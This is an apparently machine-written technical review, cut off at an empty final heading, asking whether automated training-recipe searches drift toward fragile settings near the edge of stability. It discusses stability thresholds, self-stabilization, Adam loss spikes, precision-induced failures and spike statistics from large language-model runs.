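# Do automated searches for training recipes drift toward fragile, nearly unstable settings?

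## Training recipes, the searches that tune them, and what "fragile" means

A training recipe is the set of choices that define a neural network's training run, including the optimizer, the learning rate and its schedule, the batch size, the architecture and the numerical precision. People long made these choices by hand, but programs now make many of them. A hyperparameter tuner starts many training runs and keeps the settings with the best score, and an AI agent can edit the training code and keep the edits that help. The question is whether such searches tend to find recipes that score well but are fragile, meaning so close to failure that a slightly higher learning rate, a different random seed or a larger model would ruin the result.

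*The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2024) maps which settings let a small network train and which make it blow up, and finds endless fine detail in the border between them. It adds that the best-performing hyperparameters are "typically near the edge of instability", and that meta-training, the automated tuning of a training procedure, "seeks out this region". Sohl-Dickstein had helped to build such systems, so the remark deserves some weight. But the paper's experiments were grid searches over pairs of settings in a network with one hidden layer of sixteen units, and involved no meta-training. The remark is best read as two hypotheses, that good recipes lie near instability and that automated search moves toward them.

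### Gradient descent and its settings

Training lowers the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. Gradient descent does this in small steps. At each step it computes the gradient, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient

The learning rate η sets the length of the step. Most real runs estimate the gradient from a random batch of data, and most language models train with AdamW, an optimizer that rescales the step separately for each weight. A schedule changes η as the run goes on. For most of its language models, *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical schedule, in which η rises during the first 4% of steps, stays level, and decays over the last 20%. The seed is the number that fixes a run's random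 choices. For the language models in *PolyPythias* (2025), those choices are the initial weights and the order of the data.

Training the same network at many learning rates and plotting the final loss against learning rate gives a curve that Ishikawa, Yokota and Karakida (2026), in *Measuring the local shape of learning-rate transfer curves*, describe as typically U-shaped.

On the low side of the U, the loss worsens gradually because the run has not got far by the time it ends. On the high side, it climbs steeply because training becomes unstable. A search that sets the learning rate a little too high may therefore ruin the run, whereas setting it a little too low only makes the loss slightly worse. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026) builds this asymmetry into its analysis.

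### A search wrapped around a training run

Tuning a recipe means solving one optimization problem inside another. The inner loop is the training run, which finds weights for a given recipe. The outer loop changes the recipe according to how training runs turn out. In the notation of *Stability and Generalization of Bilevel Programming in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2021), slightly simplified, with r for the recipe and w for the weights:

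- Outer loop: r* = the recipe r that minimizes validation loss at w*(r)
- Inner loop: w*(r) = the weights w that minimize training loss under recipe r

Validation loss is the loss on data held back from training, which stops the outer loop from rewarding mere memorization.

The simplest outer loops try settings from a grid or at random and keep whichever gives the lowest validation loss, as *A Gradient-based Bilevel Optimization Approach for Tuning Hyperparameters in Machine Learning* (2020) describes. Bayesian search fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose the next trial. Evolutionary search makes random changes to the recipes that have done best. Gradient-based meta-training differentiates the validation loss with respect to the recipe. It can tune an entire update rule this way, producing a learned optimizer. *Bilevel Programming for Hyperparameter Optimization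 and Meta-Learning* (2018) treats meta-training and ordinary tuning as one two-level problem. Architecture search varies the structure of the network. AI agents rewrite the training code, so their changes aren't limited to a fixed list of settings.

*Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes, among the limits of the method, that training almost never finds the true minimum in the formula. The outer loop instead scores the weights that one run happened to reach, with one seed, after a certain number of steps. The formula also has no term for what happens at neighbouring recipes. Suppose two recipes both reach a validation loss of 3.00, but the first still works after a fourfold increase in learning rate while the second fails after an increase of 5%. The formula ranks them equally, and it would rank the second higher if that recipe reached 2.99.

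A training run that diverges while being scored gets a terrible score. The outer loop is therefore penalized for choosing unstable settings, but not for choosing settings that are only just stable.

### The local stability threshold

How large a learning rate is too large? On a simple enough loss the answer is exact. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, begin with a single weight x and a loss shaped like a parabola, with curvature a and its minimum at x*. The gradient at x is a(x − x*). One step of gradient descent therefore gives

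new error = (1 − ηa) × old error

where the error is the distance from the minimum. After t steps the original error has gone through t such multiplications. If ηa lies between 0 and 1, the weight creeps toward the minimum from one side. Between 1 and 2 it overshoots at every step, but each overshoot is smaller than the last. Once ηa exceeds 2, the multiplier is below −1 and the overshoots grow without limit.

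With a curvature of 20, one of their examples, the critical learning rate is 2/20 = 0.1. At a rate of 0.09, the multiplier is −0.8, and after twenty steps the error has shrunk to about 1% of its starting size. At 0.11, the multiplier is −1.2, and after twenty steps the error has grown to 38 times its starting size.

A network has millions or billions of weights, and its loss curves differently in different directions. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, records these curvatures. On a quadratic loss each of the Hessian's principal directions behaves like a separate one-weight problem, so the steepest-curving direction is the first to become unstable. Its curvature, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, is the sharpness. The local stability threshold is then

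η = 2 / sharpness

The threshold differs for other optimizers. With the common "heavy ball" form of momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous step to the current one, the 2 becomes 2 + 2β, so the threshold nearly doubles at β = 0.9. For optimizers such as AdamW, the relevant curvature is what remains after the optimizer rescales each weight's step.

Practitioners rarely compute any of this. *Understanding Gradient Descent on Edge of Stability in Deep Learning* (2022) notes that the sharpness is unknown in practice and that people find the learning rate by trial and error.

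### The divergence boundary is somewhere else

The derivation assumes that the curvature is constant, but in a real network it changes as the weights move. Cohen and colleagues found that the sharpness tends to rise during training until it reaches about 2/η, the local stability threshold, and then hovers there while the loss keeps falling over longer periods. They named this regime the edge of stability.

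The divergence boundary, beyond which real runs fail, is therefore different from the threshold at which a local quadratic approximation of the loss becomes unstable. At checkpoints of language-model runs, Cai and colleagues froze this approximation, corrected it for directions of negative curvature, and trained on it instead of the real loss. In the example they show, training on the approximation was stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the actual learning rate and diverged at 1.2 times, while real training was largely unaffected by such an increase. In another set of runs, they raised the peak rate to 0.04, where the estimated threshold was on average only a tenth of the rate in use. Those runs finished without diverging, though with a higher loss than runs at lower rates.

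A researcher can estimate the local threshold from a single checkpoint, but finding the divergence boundary requires training runs and a definition of failure. Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, call a run diverged if its loss stays more than 0.5 nats per token (a unit of prediction error) above its previous best for at least 600 consecutive steps. A brief loss spike from which the run recovers does not count as failure. A recipe's stability margin is its distance from the divergence boundary, for example how far one can raise the learning rate before runs fail.

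### Three kinds of fragility

A recipe is fragile if small changes make its good result disappear. A recipe may withstand some kinds of change but not others.

One measure of fragility is the share of runs that fail when only the seed changes. Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model four times on data containing 15% random tokens, and two of the runs diverged. Their full experiments use 20 seeds per setting. Runs can also diverge with ordinary data and a standard recipe. In *To FP8 and Back Again*, Lee, Bae and colleagues (2024) ran an open-source version of GPT-2 training in BF16, the usual 16-bit number format, and 18 of 188 seeds diverged within the first 5% of the planned run. None of 70 seeds did in the more precise TF32 format.

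An automated search can easily miss a failure rate of roughly 10%. If it tries such a recipe once, the run will be healthy nine times out of ten, and even three runs with different seeds will all be healthy almost three times in four. After twenty healthy runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence. Most recipes probably fail less often than this. In *Straight to Zero* (2025), five seeds per setting gave nearly identical results for a 111-million-parameter model, except under a constant schedule at the highest learning rate, where some runs spiked and never properly recovered.

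**Nudges.** Here one moves a setting and records how much quality is lost. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, define learning-rate sensitivity as

average over η of [ min(final loss at η, loss before training) − best final loss ]

with η ranging from 0.0003 to 0.3. The cap means that a run which blows up counts as no worse than an untrained network. This is a good summary of the whole curve, but it is a poor guide to one chosen recipe, because two curves with the same average can have their cliffs at very different distances from the optimum.

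Kalra and Barkeshli focus on the region near the best learning rate. They measure the learning rate in doublings and fit a parabola to the loss around the best value, so a curvature of H means that the loss rises by H/2 when the rate is one doubling off. Because a parabola is symmetric, it cannot represent a sudden rise in loss on only one side. Ishikawa and colleagues instead measure the slope of the curve, which shows how the loss responds at any given rate but is zero at the bottom of a smooth U, where a successful search stops. The stability margin seems the most useful measure for this question, but it also takes the most compute because measuring it requires making runs fail on purpose.

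**Transfer.** Developers rarely search for a large model's training recipe on the large model itself. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) calls a direct search over trillions of training tokens prohibitive even with small models, so developers tune on smaller or shorter proxy runs and carry the recipe over. Wortsman and colleagues start from reports of large runs that became unstable with hyperparameters that had worked at smaller scale. They reproduced part of this pattern, finding that without a stabilizing layer called qk-layernorm, larger models diverge at lower learning rates.

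Longer runs raise a milder problem. *Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory* (2026) concludes that reusing a short run's best settings on a long run is generally suboptimal. Under one of its rules, in which the batch also grows, a run sixteen times longer needs half the learning rate. Someone who keeps the short run's rate trains at twice the proper rate, on the steep side of the U, which lowers quality but does not necessarily make the run fail.

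Changing the number format can disrupt training more severely. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025) tested 8-bit training that included the attention computation. A Llama 3-style model with 390 million parameters diverged after 0.7 billion tokens, and one with 1.5 billion parameters diverged after 1.1 billion. A test that stopped at one billion tokens would have missed the larger model's divergence.

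Recipes from automated search can still transfer well. Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (*Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration*, 2025) ran an evolutionary search on a 50-million-parameter model, with separate settings for 13 types of module. They describe a landscape with sharp "cliffs" where training diverges. Yet when they used explicit scaling rules to transfer the recipe to a run with about 600 times the compute, it gave a 1.32-fold speed-up.

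### What "drift" would mean

The claim that searches drift toward fragile recipes is about what selection does over many rounds, so evidence about where tuned recipes sit cannot establish it alone. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) found that 150-million-parameter language models with tuned learning rates spend most of training within a factor of two of the local stability threshold. But Cohen and colleagues found that on a standard image task every reasonable learning rate leads to the edge of stability, because the sharpness rises until it reaches the threshold. A carelessly chosen rate would have ended up there too, so closeness to the local threshold is weak evidence that a search moved the recipe toward instability.

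Better evidence would come from measuring the best recipe's margin to the divergence boundary after each round of the search and checking whether that margin shrinks as the score improves. Some shrinkage would be harmless. A search that starts with too low a learning rate should raise it, and a drop in the margin from a hundredfold to fivefold doesn't make any runs fail. Shrinkage would be worrying if it continued until some seeds failed or small changes to the settings made results much worse.

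Changes to the architecture can also move the stability boundary. When Wortsman and colleagues added qk-layernorm, a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained successfully at a learning rate of 0.3, far above what such models tolerate without it. An outer loop that can change the architecture might find a similar change, which could improve both the recipe's score and its stability margin.

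## How neural networks train at the stability threshold without diverging

Neural networks routinely pass the local stability threshold and keep learning. Cohen and colleagues documented this in 2021 using full-batch gradient descent, which computes every gradient from the whole training set, so random batches could not have caused the oscillations they saw. They called the rise in sharpness leading up to the threshold "progressive sharpening."

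In one of the paper's examples, sharpness climbed from about 6 to 2,228 as a VGG network, a standard image classifier, learned CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs. The steps in this run were so small that sharpness never reached the threshold. A run that stayed below the threshold throughout would therefore need a learning rate under 2/2,228, or about 0.0009, and at least 16,622 steps. At a learning rate of 0.16, the same network finished training in 329 steps, about fifty times faster, even though the threshold at that rate is a sharpness of only 12.5.

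Another experiment shows that the learning rate was holding the sharpness down. A small network trained at η = 2/200 had settled at a sharpness of about 200. When the researchers cut the rate to 2/300, the sharpness immediately began to rise and stopped only at the new threshold of 300.

### How the oscillation lowers the sharpness

*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical episode in a small image-recognition transformer trained at η = 0.01. The sharpness reaches the threshold of 200 at around step 2,900. The weights then start to swing back and forth along the direction of greatest curvature, each swing larger than the last, until the training loss begins to rise. A quadratic loss would produce the same behavior up to this point. But then the sharpness drops quickly below 200, the swings shrink, and the loss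 resumes its fall. Similar episodes recur for the rest of the run.

A quadratic loss has the same curvature everywhere, so it can't account for the drop in sharpness. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explain it with the next term of the Taylor expansion, which describes how the curvature changes from place to place. Suppose the sharpness is λ and the weights have swung a distance x from the valley floor along the direction of greatest curvature. This adds about ½λx² to the loss. Gradient descent reduces this term partly by moving the weights toward places where λ is smaller, and the push in that direction grows with x².

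In simplified form, their model tracks just two numbers:

x(t+1) = (1 − ηλ(t)) · x(t)

λ(t+1) = λ(t) + η(a − b·x(t)²)

The first line is the one-weight calculation from the previous section. In the second, a is the strength of progressive sharpening and b is the strength of the opposing push. The sharpness rises while x² is below a/b and falls once x² is above it.

Take η = 0.01, so that the threshold is 200, and set a = b = 100. With almost no oscillation the sharpness then gains one unit per step, and it stops rising when the swing reaches a size of 1. Starting at the threshold with a swing of 0.2, the equations give:

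| Step | Sharpness λ | Multiplier 1 − ηλ | Size of swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | −1.00 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 209 | −1.09 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 216 | −1.16 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 213 | −1.13 | 1.87 |
| 28 | 197 | −0.97 | 2.57 |
| 35 | 177 | −0.77 | 0.77 |
| 42 | 182 | −0.82 | 0.15 |

For the first twenty steps the sharpness is above the threshold and the swing grows, slowly at first. Once the swing exceeds 1, the sharpness starts to fall. It is back below 200 by step 28, when the swing is near its largest, and it keeps falling because the swing is still large. The swing then dies away, and progressive sharpening raises the sharpness again, back to 200 at around step 60.

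The steps in this example are coarse, so the next cycle is larger than the first. In the smooth version of the equations, which has the same form as the classic predator-prey model, every cycle repeats exactly. In the real networks that Damian and colleagues trained, the cycles shrank. After a few cycles, the swing settled at the size where the two forces balance, with the sharpness at 2/η.

The loss keeps falling over the long run because the cycle involves only two directions, the steepest one and the one in which the sharpness changes. Movement in all the others continues, and a large learning rate makes it fast. Damian and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions and for a limited number of steps, gradient descent stays close to a path that reduces the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. Their predictions matched the behavior of small fully connected and convolutional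 networks trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and a two-layer transformer that classified the sentiment of sentences. Cohen and colleagues later derived an equation for the path with the oscillation averaged out. The loss along this path falls steadily even while the measured loss jumps up and down.

### Why runs end up at the threshold

The self-correction model takes progressive sharpening as given, and in 2024 its cause was still unexplained. Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, offers an argument that does without it. For any single step of full-batch gradient descent,

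change in loss = −½ · (step length)² · (2/η − curvature along the step)

where the curvature is a weighted average over the stretch of weights that the step crosses. The loss falls if this curvature is below 2/η and rises if it is above. Now add up all the steps of a run. The left side becomes the total change in loss, which is limited because the loss can't fall below some minimum. If the squared step lengths keep accumulating, the gap between 2/η and the curvature must therefore shrink on average.

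For example, suppose η is 0.01 and the loss falls by 2 in total. The average curvature along the steps (giving longer steps more weight) has to be 196 by the time the squared step lengths add up to 1, and 199.6 by the time they add up to 10.

The theorem doesn't cover runs whose steps shrink too quickly to add up to the length the argument requires, so a small enough learning rate can still avoid the threshold. The theorem also concerns curvature along the optimizer's steps, which can be lower than the sharpness.

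Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, trained the same CIFAR-10 networks with ten optimizers at learning rates spanning more than seven orders of magnitude to find where the threshold starts to matter. At the lowest rates, the sharpness ended below its starting value. At intermediate rates, it rose by an amount that depended on the architecture but hardly at all on the optimizer, once they had put the learning rates on a common scale. The sharpness followed the threshold only at high rates, which were also the only rates where the choice of optimizer made much difference. Progressive sharpening is thus common but not inevitable. If the learning rate is high enough to put the threshold below the network's initial sharpness, the sharpness has to fall instead.

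### Momentum, Adam and random batches

Hardly anyone trains a language model with plain full-batch gradient descent. *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) extended the finding to Adam, on which AdamW is based, and to several related optimizers. Adam divides each weight's step by a running measure of that weight's recent gradients. With Adam's usual momentum setting, β₁ = 0.9, the sharpness after this rescaling, called the preconditioned sharpness, rose to 38/η and stayed there.

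The 38 comes from momentum. Adam steps along a running average of recent gradients, and when the weights swing back and forth at every step, successive gradients nearly cancel in that average. With β₁ = 0.9 only one nineteenth of the swinging part survives, so the curvature can be nineteen times higher before the swings grow. In general,

threshold = (2/η) · (1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁)

The heavy-ball threshold in the previous section, 3.8/η at the same momentum, is ten times lower than Adam's because heavy ball takes steps ten times longer for the same η. Its steps are longer because it adds past gradients together, while Adam averages them. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) suggests that Adam's higher threshold, together with the rescaling, may be why Adam is so forgiving.

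Unlike plain gradient descent, Adam can stay in regions where the raw sharpness is far above gradient descent's threshold, because it takes smaller steps for weights with large gradients. In the 2022 experiments, the raw sharpness usually kept rising while the preconditioned sharpness stayed at 38/η. High raw sharpness in an Adam run is therefore not evidence that the run is about to fail.

These formulas are more accurate for some optimizers than for others. Lee and Lee (2026), in *The Road Taken*, trained a small network with thirteen full-batch optimizers at five learning rates each and divided the measured sharpness by the predicted threshold. For heavy ball, Adam and AdamW, the typical ratio was 0.95 to 0.97. For plain gradient descent it rose from 0.90 at the lowest rate to 1.62 at the highest, and for AdaGrad, an older adaptive method, it reached 21. They explain that a run can far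 exceed the predicted threshold because the formulas assume the worst case, in which every step points along the steepest-curving direction, whereas real steps often point elsewhere. When they used the curvature along the actual steps, the typical ratio stayed at or below about 1 for every optimizer.

Random batches move the sharpness the other way. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, add noise to the self-correction model for stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a small batch. Noise keeps the weights swinging even when the multiplier alone would damp the motion. The swing can then reach the size that stops progressive sharpening while the sharpness is still below 2/η. In the notation used above, with σ² for the variance of the gradient noise along the steepest direction, the sharpness settles at

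λ = 2/η − ηbσ²/(2a)

Halving the batch size roughly doubles the noise variance, which doubles the gap. The formula agreed with measurements on several kinds of small network trained on CIFAR-10.

In these runs, the "batch sharpness", the curvature of each batch's own loss along that batch's gradient, settles at 2/η. Because this measure governs the dynamics of a small-batch run, this gap is not a stability margin. A researcher who measured only the ordinary sharpness would conclude that the run had room to spare when it had already reached the threshold.

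### Measurements on language models

Computing the sharpness takes many products of the Hessian with a vector, and some of the fast attention code in modern training can't compute these at all. Most studies therefore used networks with around 10 million parameters. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sharpness with a measure that needs much less computation. This measure, the critical sharpness, is 2 divided by the smallest learning rate at which the optimizer's next step would raise the loss. If the loss first rises at a learning rate of 0.004, the critical sharpness is 500. To find that rate, the method keeps the direction of the step fixed and doubles or halves the learning rate until it has bracketed the answer, then narrows the bracket. This usually takes five or six evaluations of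 the loss.

Kalra and colleagues first checked critical sharpness on GPT-style models small enough for the full sharpness calculation. The preconditioned sharpness fell while the learning rate was warming up, stayed at the threshold while the rate was constant, and rose again when the rate decayed. Critical sharpness followed a similar pattern at slightly lower values. The two measures can still differ. Kalra and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the learning rate had to reach 40 divided by the sharpness, twenty times the textbook value, before a step raised the loss.

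They then applied the measure to public checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. After an early drop, its critical sharpness rose through the rest of pre-training on 4 trillion tokens and through a further stage of 50 billion tokens. This is good evidence of progressive sharpening at a realistic scale, but weaker evidence for the edge of stability. The learning rate fell for almost all of training, which raised the threshold, and the measurements do not show the curvature reaching it.

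Cai and colleagues tested for the edge of stability more directly, on models with 43 million to 787 million parameters. They built the frozen quadratic mentioned in the previous section by recording the slope and curvature of the loss for each batch at a checkpoint. They then ran the optimizer on the resulting quadratics at a range of learning rates around the one used in training, with the same sequence of batches at every rate, and noted the lowest rate at which the weights diverged from the checkpoint. If this rate is close to the one used in training, the run is at the edge of stability.

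Negative curvature would spoil the comparison. In some directions the loss curves downward, like the top of a hill, and gradient descent on a quadratic diverges along those directions at any learning rate. With a curvature of −2 and η = 0.01, the multiplier is 1.02, and the distance from the hilltop grows sevenfold in a hundred steps. A lower learning rate only slows the divergence. Real training can avoid diverging this way because the real loss does not keep curving downward forever. Cai and colleagues found some negative curvature throughout training and named the condition the "edge of convexity". After warm-up, the magnitude of the negative curvature was at most a tenth of the largest positive curvature.

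They cancel it by adding a bowl-shaped term to the quadratic, just steep enough to offset the most negative curvature, so any remaining divergence must come from too high a learning rate. The added term also steepens the directions that already curve upward. This could lower the estimated threshold by up to about 9%, which is too little to change the overall conclusion.

Across more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 runs, the quadratic usually began to diverge close to the learning rate in use. There were two main exceptions:

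- **After learning-rate decay.** A lower rate raises the threshold, and the run becomes stable by the quadratic measure. Sometimes the curvature then climbed until the run was back at the edge, as it had in the 2021 experiment. After a large enough cut it didn't return before training ended.
- **At small batch sizes.** In their smallest model, runs with batches of 512 and 1,024 were at the edge for much of the phase with a constant rate, and a run with batches of 256 for less of it. Below a certain batch size, the quadratic stayed stable at every rate they tried once the early phase was over.

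The batch size at which the edge appears varied across five datasets. It tended to be larger for datasets where training with a large batch can still reach nearly the best final loss.

### Why a run at the threshold need not be fragile

The self-correction model can explain why, in the example from Cai and colleagues, a 20% higher learning rate made the quadratic diverge but hardly affected real training. Raising η from 0.01 to 0.012 lowers the threshold from 200 to 167. The sharpness is now above the threshold, so the swings grow until they push it down to about 167, and training continues. On the frozen quadratic, the curvature can't fall, so the swings keep growing.

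The same adjustment makes the local threshold a poor guide to the stability margin. By Cohen and colleagues' account, the VGG network would settle at a sharpness of about 200 if trained at a learning rate of 0.01 and about 12.5 if trained at 0.16. Both runs would be exactly at their thresholds. Yet the first recipe can withstand at least a sixteenfold increase in learning rate, because the network trains successfully at 0.16, while the second might have a great deal of room left or almost none. Comparing sharpness with the threshold doesn't reveal this difference, so an automated search that ends at the edge of stability hasn't necessarily found a fragile recipe.

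Self-correction may not always prevent divergence, because the swings have to grow before they can lower the sharpness. Damian and colleagues point out that if the sharpness starts far above 2/η, the weights may diverge before this happens. They suggest that warm-up helps because raising the learning rate gradually lets the sharpness fall in small stages. A search that shortens the warm-up to save steps could remove this protection even if it leaves the peak learning rate unchanged.

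The theory also covers only one unstable direction. In practice, several directions reach the threshold one after another, and Damian and colleagues found the motion "significantly more chaotic" once they had. Some of their runs, especially those with the logistic loss commonly used for classification, broke an assumption about how smoothly the curvature changes and needed a more general version of the equations. The theory does not guarantee that the swings stay small enough to be harmless, and large ones can appear as loss spikes. It also assumes that the learning rate stays constant during the correction, which is not true of a tuner that cuts the rate whenever the curvature rises.

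In their language-model tests, Cai and colleagues locate the point where the quadratic fails, and their comparison with real training covers a limited number of steps from a checkpoint. The tests show that crossing the local threshold does not cause immediate failure. They do not measure what matters most, which is how much further the learning rate could rise before a full run diverged and how often runs with other seeds would fail at the same setting.

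## How training fails near the threshold: loss spikes and an irregular boundary

When self-correction comes too late, the loss jumps. Most of these loss spikes pass within a few steps, but some end the run.

### When Adam's average lags behind the gradients

Adam's divisor for each weight is the square root of v, a running average of squared gradients:

new v = β₂ × old v + (1 − β₂) × gradient²

This normally protects the run. If the weights start to swing, the gradients grow, v grows with them, and the steps get shorter.

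In *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show how the protection can fail. They ran Adam on the loss ½θ², which has a single weight θ. Plain gradient descent converges on this loss at any learning rate below 2, but under Adam the loss fell steadily and then shot up, even at learning rates far below that. A change in curvature can't explain the spike, because the curvature of this loss is 1 everywhere.

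As θ nears the minimum, the gradient shrinks, and v then shrinks too. Because Adam divides by √v, the effective learning rate η/√v rises. With the usual momentum, the threshold on this loss is an effective rate of 38, which matches the 38/η of the previous section. In one run with β₂ = 0.99, the effective rate crossed this threshold at step 782. The weight began to swing and the gradients grew, but they were still much smaller than the older gradients in the average, so v kept falling. √v fell by about 0.5% per step until step 845. At that pace, the effective rate reached about 37% above the threshold, where each swing is three times as large as the one before. The gradients only then became large enough to push v back up, and the loss recovered.

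With β₂ = 0.5 and less momentum, v kept up with the gradients. That run had no spike and settled into mild oscillation at the edge of stability.

β₂ matters so much because it determines how large a gradient must be to raise v quickly. At the default value of 0.999, a gradient has to be 32 times √v to double v in a single step. At 0.95, which many recent language models use, 4.6 times is enough. Lowering the learning rate over time is a less reliable remedy than lowering β₂. Bai and colleagues prove that on the one-weight loss, if β₂ is close enough to 1, a learning rate that decays as a fractional power of the step number still eventually crosses the threshold.

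In networks with many weights, steps often point away from the direction of steepest curvature, so crossing the threshold does not immediately cause a spike. In a small network that Bai and colleagues trained with Adam, the preconditioned sharpness passed the threshold at step 179, but the loss jumped only at step 184, when the curvature along the gradient also passed the threshold. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, similarly found that several curvatures in a small transformer trained by gradient descent were 5% to 14% above 2/η without divergence, while the curvature along the step was equal to 2/η.

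Bai and colleagues then trained a transformer with about 10 million parameters and saw seven spikes. Before each one, v in some layers shrank by a factor of 0.999003 per step, almost exactly the β₂ of 0.999, as happens when new gradients contribute almost nothing. During all seven spikes, the curvature along the gradient stayed above the threshold for three consecutive steps. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the test is poor at warning of spikes because checking any step requires the measurement from the next one. In a 187-million-parameter language model trained on 100 billion tokens, lower values of β₂ consistently gave fewer spikes.

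A search that changes settings during a run could itself cause this lag. *COPUS* (2026), which describes a system for adjusting the batch size during training, reports spikes that are most visible when the batch size and learning rate jump. It attributes them to Adam's average still reflecting the old gradients. The spikes all passed within a few steps.

### Rounding errors that build up late in a run

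Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, studied a slower failure that they call a time-bomb spike. The loss looks normal for most of the run, then rises and never comes back down. Two of their 404-million-parameter models had nearly identical loss curves through most of a 96-billion-token run. Then the one with the higher learning rate stopped improving and got steadily worse.

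The trouble starts in the last layer, which gives every possible next token a score called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits. The gradient for this layer sums to zero across the vocabulary, so plain gradient descent cannot shift all the logits up or down together. Adam can, because it rescales the updates for common and rare tokens by different amounts, so the updates no longer cancel. The average logit then keeps drifting away from zero.

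The drift would be harmless in exact arithmetic. Suppose two tokens have logits of 1.4 and 0.6, which makes the first about 2.2 times as likely as the second. Adding 200 to both logits doesn't change that ratio. But between 128 and 256, BF16, a 16-bit format, can represent only whole numbers. Both 201.4 and 200.6 round to 201, so the two tokens become equally likely.

To test whether rounding caused the failure, Chen and colleagues trained 28-million-parameter models on 16 billion tokens and changed only the precision of the last layer. Models that both stored and computed this layer in BF16 failed first. Those that stored it in 32 bits but computed in BF16, the standard arrangement for large runs, failed later. Models that used 32 bits for both stayed stable across all five seeds, although their logits also grew. In the runs that failed, the rounding error rose by orders of magnitude before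 the loss began to rise. Three remedies that work in different ways, including training the last layer with plain momentum instead of AdamW, all kept the error small and prevented the failure.

This experiment is convincing for small models in extreme conditions. The precision comparison used a peak learning rate of 0.1 and no weight decay, which normally pulls weights toward zero and delays these failures. The researchers warn that the findings may not fully transfer to larger models under normal settings. If they do transfer, a search could easily pick a recipe that fails late in training at lower precision, because it would score well in any trial that ended before the failure, and also in a long trial at higher precision.

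Chen and colleagues treat fast spikes, which recover, as a separate problem from time bombs. In five pairs of runs with matching seeds, adding learnable scaling factors to the normalization layers greatly reduced fast spikes, but time bombs still appeared in models with these factors. Skipping the batches that seemed to trigger fast spikes only postponed the spikes.

### Spikes in large runs

Two reports from the K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models give unusually detailed counts of loss spikes. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a 70-billion-parameter model trained for 1.25 million steps. The team counted a spike whenever the loss rose above its recent median by more than five times its typical fluctuation. The vast majority of spikes occurred in the first 40% of training.

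The team did not intervene in narrow spikes, since these often correct themselves. Wide spikes sometimes damaged the model's later performance on benchmarks. An automatic monitor restarted the run from an earlier checkpoint, but only if the loss had stayed above one threshold for a whole window of steps and had also exceeded a second, higher threshold. One severe spike, near step 464,000, triggered a restart.

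*K2-Horizon* (2026) applies the same spike measure to six newer models. An episode lasts from the onset of a spike until the loss settles again. The counts include episodes in training that the team later discarded when it returned to a checkpoint. A rollback is a return to a checkpoint earlier than the most recent one. The 375B model trained in two phases on different data, and the 375B and 36B models use only some of their parameters for each token.

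| Model | Steps | Spike episodes | Share in first 40% of run | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 600,000 | 67 | 91% | 3 |
| 3.7B | 1,100,000 | 226 | 46% | 1 |
| 7B | 1,100,000 | 509 | 43% | 43 |
| 32B | 1,100,000 | 105 | 52% | 13 |
| 36B | 1,100,000 | 33 | 67% | 5 |
| 375B, phase 1 | 210,000 | 267 | 49% | 29 |
| 375B, phase 2 | 240,000 | 109 | 62% | 11 |

If spikes were equally likely at every step, 40% of them would fall in the first 40% of the run. The 7B model comes close to that. The 0.9B model, which had 91% of its spikes in that period, was the only one whose learning rate decayed during this stage of training. The others stayed at their peak rate after warm-up, and the team suspects that this is why they kept having spikes. K2-V2, which had a decaying rate and early spikes, fits the pattern. However, this evidence only compares runs that also differ in other ways. The 0.9B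 model, for example, was the smallest and trained on the fewest tokens.

Half of the loss spikes that remained in the 375B model's final history of phase 1 lasted four steps or fewer, but the typical spike peaked at about 17 times the usual fluctuation. In one much worse spike, the loss climbed from about 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. The team went back about 2,000 steps and trained through the same stretch again without trouble.

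The loss spikes came with almost no warning. Gradient size helped predict a spike only in the last ten steps before it, when each standard deviation of increase (on a log scale) nearly doubled the odds. Between 11 and 100 steps ahead, it had no measurable predictive value. The team notes that even the late rise may be the beginning of the spike itself.

The final loss curve leaves out much of this instability. In phase 1 of the 375B run, 69% of the spike episodes occurred in stretches of training that were later discarded, so they never affected the finished model. An outer loop that scores a recipe by its final loss would not penalize a run for needing 29 rollbacks, provided the rollbacks worked. Good recovery software therefore removes part of the penalty that would otherwise steer a search away from unstable recipes.

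### Why the cause is still disputed

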